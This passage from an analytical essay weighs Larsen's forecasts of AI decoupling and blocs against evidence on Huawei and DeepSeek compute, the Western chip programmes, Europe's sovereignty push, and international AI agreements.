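The evidence on computing power so far favours supporters of export controls. The lead may not last, because Epoch AI also expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly and to stop being Huawei's main constraint from about 2028. After that, the weakness of each chip would be mostly what holds Huawei back, and the controls on lithography machines help to preserve that weakness.

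### Horinger and DeepSeek

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In December, however, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial live traffic.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used records of Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a wide 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is still one of the largest AI data centres in China, and only two others that they examined were likely to match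 or slightly exceed it.

DeepSeek made its statement on 1 December, when it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the first piece of the answer arrived within 277 milliseconds for half of all requests over two hours of normal service. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

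Both reports can be true because they cover different things. Epoch AI estimated one site's computing power. DeepSeek described how well a set of chips runs a finished model, and "substantial" traffic could be almost any share of its total. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Serving users is easier to divide up, since separate small groups of chips can answer different requests.

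The Ascend 950 is also better suited to running models than to training them. To produce each token, a chip must read large amounts of data from its memory, so memory speed often matters more than computing power. DeepSeek used the 950DT version, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, that chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory speed.

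DeepSeek's requests also needed less computation than their length suggests. They averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, the length of a short novel, but DeepSeek had already processed most of that text and could reuse the stored results.

The service can still make good money. 叶 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* that DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000. At DeepSeek's reported rate, a chip running around the clock would bring in that much in about 50 days, before the cost of servers, electricity and staff. The revenue figure comes from a two-hour sample and may overstate the average, but a chip does not have to match Nvidia's best to be worth buying.

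DeepSeek's code may matter more for self-sufficiency than its traffic. Developers have long written AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and have had to spend a lot of time adapting it to Huawei's chips. Larsen doesn't mention CUDA, although it has tied Chinese developers to an American supplier more tightly than TensorFlow or PyTorch have. Other companies can now copy DeepSeek's solutions for free, as Chu (2026) explains in the state-run Global Times article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. But the code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek hasn't committed itself to Chinese hardware.

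### The American and European chip programmes

Europe and the United States are also paying for chip factories, and Larsen cites their programmes as signs of the same desire for sovereignty. The European Chips Act set a target of raising Europe's share of world chip production from 9% to 20% by 2030. Because the European Commission expected the world market to double, Europe would need to quadruple its output.

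Europe is very unlikely to meet its target. The Commission forecast in July 2024 that its share would be 11.7% in 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in April 2025 that the target was out of reach at the current pace. It noted that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion expected under the act, with the rest to come from national governments and industry. Three months later Intel cancelled the largest project, a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany.

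The American CHIPS and Science Act has produced more. It offered $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, plus a tax credit for new factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC, one of the main recipients, began making advanced chips at its Arizona factory in late 2024, and a year later Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for its Blackwell chips. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan then for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory.

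Intel, the largest American recipient of subsidies, fared worse. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the struggling company, paying largely with subsidies it had already promised. Although the government took no board seat, its stake resembled the minority state shareholdings in technology companies that Larsen had described as a Chinese practice.

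## Is AI dividing into separate blocs?

Larsen makes two forecasts in the Brookings essay about where decoupling will lead. In the first, China, the United States and Europe each have a separate digital ecosystem with its own rules. In the second, the United States and the EU form one bloc and China another, a split he expects to continue "under the current political climate". He doesn't explain how the two forecasts fit together, but each follows from his comparison of the three powers.

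| Larsen's comparison | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights as a limit on government use of AI | US and EU | China |
| Willingness to regulate AI | EU and China | US |
| Home to the largest technology companies | US and China | EU |

The forecast of two camps depends on a shared commitment to human rights, which Larsen thinks will hold the Americans and Europeans together even if they regulate AI differently. The forecast of three systems also depends on how the powers compare in regulation and companies. Europe has stricter rules than the United States and few technology giants of its own, so it has reasons to want independence from American suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

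A hospital in Lyon might store its scans with Amazon and analyse them with a model from OpenAI. If the world divides into two camps, the hospital can keep both suppliers and need only avoid Chinese ones. If it divides into three, French officials will press the hospital to find European replacements. The two forecasts are compatible as long as Europe keeps its own rules but trusts American technology, but they conflict once Europe starts trying to replace that technology.

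In his doctoral thesis, finished about six months before the essay, Larsen expected only two diverging forms of AI governance, an American one based on free markets and a Chinese one based on state direction. He judged it "implausible" that the EU's approach could be a middle ground between them. The EU may regulate as actively as China, but like the United States it appeals to human rights when it condemns the use of AI for social control. Larsen therefore gave more weight to agreement on rights than to agreement on how much to regulate.

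### The alliance with Europe

The TTC, Larsen's main evidence for a transatlantic alliance, did some useful work. At its second summit, in the Paris suburb of Saclay in May 2022, the US and the EU agreed to share more information about technical standards and about exports of critical technology to countries such as Russia. They also discussed an early warning system for disruptions to the chip supply. A year later they published shared definitions of 65 AI terms, which are necessary if two governments want their rules to mean the same thing.

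The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. It did not hold another before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, or during the rest of that year. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) still counts the council as a sign that international coordination has not disappeared, but calls such efforts "limited".

The two sides have also disagreed about what human rights require. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US State Department denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act. It accused him and four other Europeans of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

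In a 2023 essay drawn from her book *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford wrote that the American model treats free speech as the fundamental right, while the European one balances it against others, such as privacy and dignity. Larsen's comparison on human rights hides this difference because his example is social scoring, which both the United States and the EU condemned. The two would not belong in the same group if the example were hate speech on a social network.

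Bradford nevertheless thought it plausible that the United States would move closer to the EU, mainly because both feared China's influence. She also warned that lobbying and deadlock in Congress might prevent it. Her expectation has turned out about as wrong as Larsen's, although neither could easily have foreseen that an American president would threaten European allies with tariffs, and even military force, over Greenland.

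The alliance has lasted better on keeping technology from China, and there are still roughly two camps on advanced chips. Weymouth notes that Washington coordinated its chip controls with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

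### Europe's dependence on American suppliers

Most of Larsen's examples of the fear of being cut off concern China, but Europeans now fear losing their American suppliers too. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. That autumn the court chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from a German state-owned company. Huawei had likewise replaced American technology after US restrictions, on a much larger scale, but the court is based in the Netherlands, an American ally.

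Europeans also worry about who can read their data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever those companies store it. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the British cloud company Civo, which calls this "a structural condition of the infrastructure". Civo competes with the American cloud companies, so it stands to gain from this worry. But in June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Storing the data in Paris would not solve this problem, so European officials now care about who owns a data centre as well as where it is.

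Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe Europe's response in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report by Brookings and the Brussels think tank CEPS. Members of several parties in the European Parliament launched an initiative called EuroStack in late 2024, and its supporters want about €300 billion invested in shared digital infrastructure over ten years. The European Commission plans "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. At a summit in November 2025, France and Germany proposed a task force on digital sovereignty and more open-source software in public offices.

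These policies aim partly to reduce dependence on American companies. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital technology, but the Commission would want more data centres even if it trusted every supplier. *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026), published by the think tank FEPS, argues for European independence but also calls for a new multilateral digital order based on agreements at the United Nations. Some European advocates of sovereignty would therefore not accept that they are building a bloc.

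Europe is not close to having a separate system either. The gigafactories will need advanced chips, and Europe has no maker that can replace Nvidia. European companies account for 7% of the world's corporate research spending on software and internet technology, while American and Chinese companies together account for over 85%. Germany's planned AI system for public services, which Weymouth describes, will run in a cloud owned by the German company SAP but use OpenAI's technology. German officials would gain more control over where the data goes but still need an American company for the model.

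Larsen's forecast of three systems has become a more accurate description of what European governments want, but it is still far from describing the technology they use. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, captures the political change by describing a contest between America and China and, through them, "between Washington and its allies".

### Are companies the real cause?

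Larsen attributes the division mainly to mistrust between governments, but Weymouth thinks governments are responding to the power of private companies. He calls a handful of these companies "digital warlords". He estimates that Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres and that TSMC makes 65% of the world's contract-manufactured chips. Such companies can decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms. Trade law does little to restrain them because governments designed it to restrain each other.

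Weymouth argues that states therefore form "techno-blocs", alliances that include companies as partners. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed to adopt American security standards and offered money and cheap energy in return for Nvidia's chips. A country can belong to several blocs at once. An Emirati investment fund is also helping to pay for data centres in France, which promotes its AI strategy as an alternative to American and Chinese dominance. These overlapping ties make it hard to place the Emirates in the separate national ecosystems that Larsen describes.

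Weymouth is more convincing about the shape of the blocs than about their cause. His explanation fits the EU, which wrote the Digital Markets Act to restrain large platforms, but it fits American export controls less well. Washington imposed those controls to hold back China, over the objections of Nvidia, the most powerful "warlord". Weymouth could reply that states sometimes recruit companies and sometimes restrain them. But if both count as responses to corporate power, it is hard to think of a policy that would count against his theory.

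The American decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable is a better test because it involved the power of both a company and a government. A European official would have had reason to worry about the company beforehand, but afterwards the American government was surely the larger worry, which is closer to Larsen's explanation. The two accounts also overlap, since Weymouth describes American and Chinese policy as "AI mercantilism", almost the same term Larsen used three years earlier.

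### Rules and technology can divide differently

Bradford distinguishes a market-driven American model of regulation, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. She rejects the idea that the main contest is between the United States and China, arguing that the American model is losing its appeal and that other countries are left to choose between the European and Chinese models. As evidence of Europe's influence, she points out that nearly 150 countries have privacy laws, most of them similar to the EU's.

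This is a contest over rules, whereas Larsen usually writes about rules and supply chains together. A country can easily follow one bloc's rules and buy another's technology. Brazil, for instance, could copy a European privacy law, buy Chinese network equipment and use an American chatbot. Bradford's own example of Chinese influence has little to do with rules. China's Export-Import Bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million and waived most of the interest, and in return Pakistan chose Huawei for its 5G network without a competitive tender. The loan is poor evidence that Pakistan admired China's approach to regulation.

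Larsen says little about such countries, which is one of the larger gaps in his essay. Stanford FSI treats emerging economies and middle powers as increasingly important partners, customers and suppliers, and thinks the United States has only a short time to influence how AI spreads to them. If these countries keep buying from several sides, the world could have three centres of power without dividing into three closed blocs.

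Tanner and colleagues give the strongest reason to expect this. They divide AI into layers, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and applications, and conclude that almost no country can control all of them. They instead recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies the foreign suppliers it depends on at each layer, finds alternatives for the riskiest ones and insists on technical standards that make switching easier.

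Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION project develops language models for Southeast Asia, because developers there thought existing models had an American bias. The project first built on Meta's openly available Llama, then switched to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither Washington nor Beijing could stop Singapore from changing supplier, although it still depended on foreign technology. Open models like these work against Larsen's forecast, because a user can download one from a rival bloc and keep it.

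Chip suppliers are much harder to switch. A government can't end its dependence on Nvidia by diversifying if Nvidia supplies nearly the whole market, and Tanner and colleagues concede that contracts offer limited protection in a geopolitical crisis. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and a policy of keeping markets open would suit them. The report says donations did not influence its findings. Readers can easily check its argument about chips and minerals against the supply chains, but they might be more careful with its claim that interdependence can be managed.

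Tanner and colleagues disagree with Larsen less than it first appears. He argues that trying to achieve complete sovereignty causes fragmentation, not that any country will achieve it. They agree that it could cause fragmentation, and warn of incompatible "AI islands" and wasted public money. They differ from him mainly in thinking that governments can get much of the security they want without seeking complete sovereignty.

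### Can rival powers still agree on AI?

Larsen expects fragmentation to make international agreement harder. Roberts, Hine and Floridi (2023), in *Digital Sovereignty, Digital Expansionism, and the Prospects for Global AI Governance*, are also pessimistic, but they put more weight on what states do beyond their borders. While Larsen describes technology markets retreating into the nation state, they see China, the EU and the United States also extending their control outwards, which they call digital expansionism. For example, the American ban on selling chips made with American technology to Huawei applied to factories in Taiwan, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems to users in Europe.

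A treaty to leave one another alone would be harder for the powers to agree on if each one's rules already extend into the others' territory than if each only wanted control at home. Roberts and colleagues also blame competitive rhetoric, particularly from the United States, but they see data governance and technical standards as areas where rivals might begin to build trust.

Larsen similarly suggested in his thesis that countries might agree on technical practices such as audits and ways of governing recommender systems. There is some convergence, since the EU, China and Illinois all require some kind of audit or security assessment. But China's rules also promote approved content, so an American auditor and a Chinese one could use the same method to look for different faults. Agreement on how to test a system is worth having, but it would not settle what the system should be allowed to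 do.

Larsen's thesis is more hopeful than his essay. In the thesis, he calls his own scenario of two diverging systems "speculative at best" and says it is equally plausible that new international forums will bring countries' practices into line. He adds in a footnote that he is sympathetic to that outcome. In the essay, he writes that decoupling diminishes the prospects for cooperation and cites the thesis in support, without mentioning that he considered successful cooperation equally plausible there.

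Governments have reached some agreements since then. In November 2023 the United States, China, the EU and more than two dozen other signatories endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement had any means of enforcement. But both came after Washington imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, so the United States and China could still agree on some things despite decoupling.

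Later events fit Larsen's forecast of failure better than his explanation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and the EU endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States also stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and in January 2026 Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The Trump administration objects on principle to many international institutions, including ones unrelated to AI, and incompatible technology did not cause any of these decisions.

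China has meanwhile presented itself as a supporter of global rules. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 called for joint research and technological cooperation, and Beijing also wants an international AI institution and a role for the United Nations led by member states. These proposals suit a government that would like more influence over the rules. They don't commit China to letting foreigners inspect its most advanced models, which would be a much harder test of its willingness to cooperate.

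Britain's latest plan is also only a proposal. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes all three of Larsen's powers, and Roberts and colleagues had suggested it as a place to build trust. The independent checks resemble the audits in Larsen's thesis. Countries may find it much harder to agree on who does the checks than to endorse human control in general.

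### How the essay was received

The first responses to Larsen's essay were mostly reposts and listings. Researchers have since cited it, but nobody seems to have published an extended reply.

Tanner and colleagues cite Larsen's essay once, to support a warning about "digital authoritarianism", a phrase the essay doesn't use. They are concerned that governments can use the language of sovereignty to justify surveillance and censorship. The essay is a slightly unfortunate choice of source for this, because its account of Chinese social control includes a mistaken description of the social credit system. Tanner and colleagues don't cite Larsen on decoupling, even though their report is from the same think tank and deals with the same question.

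Roberts and colleagues also list the essay among their references. Larsen had himself drawn on an earlier paper by Hine and Floridi for his claim that "American" and "European" values were becoming the basis of an alliance.
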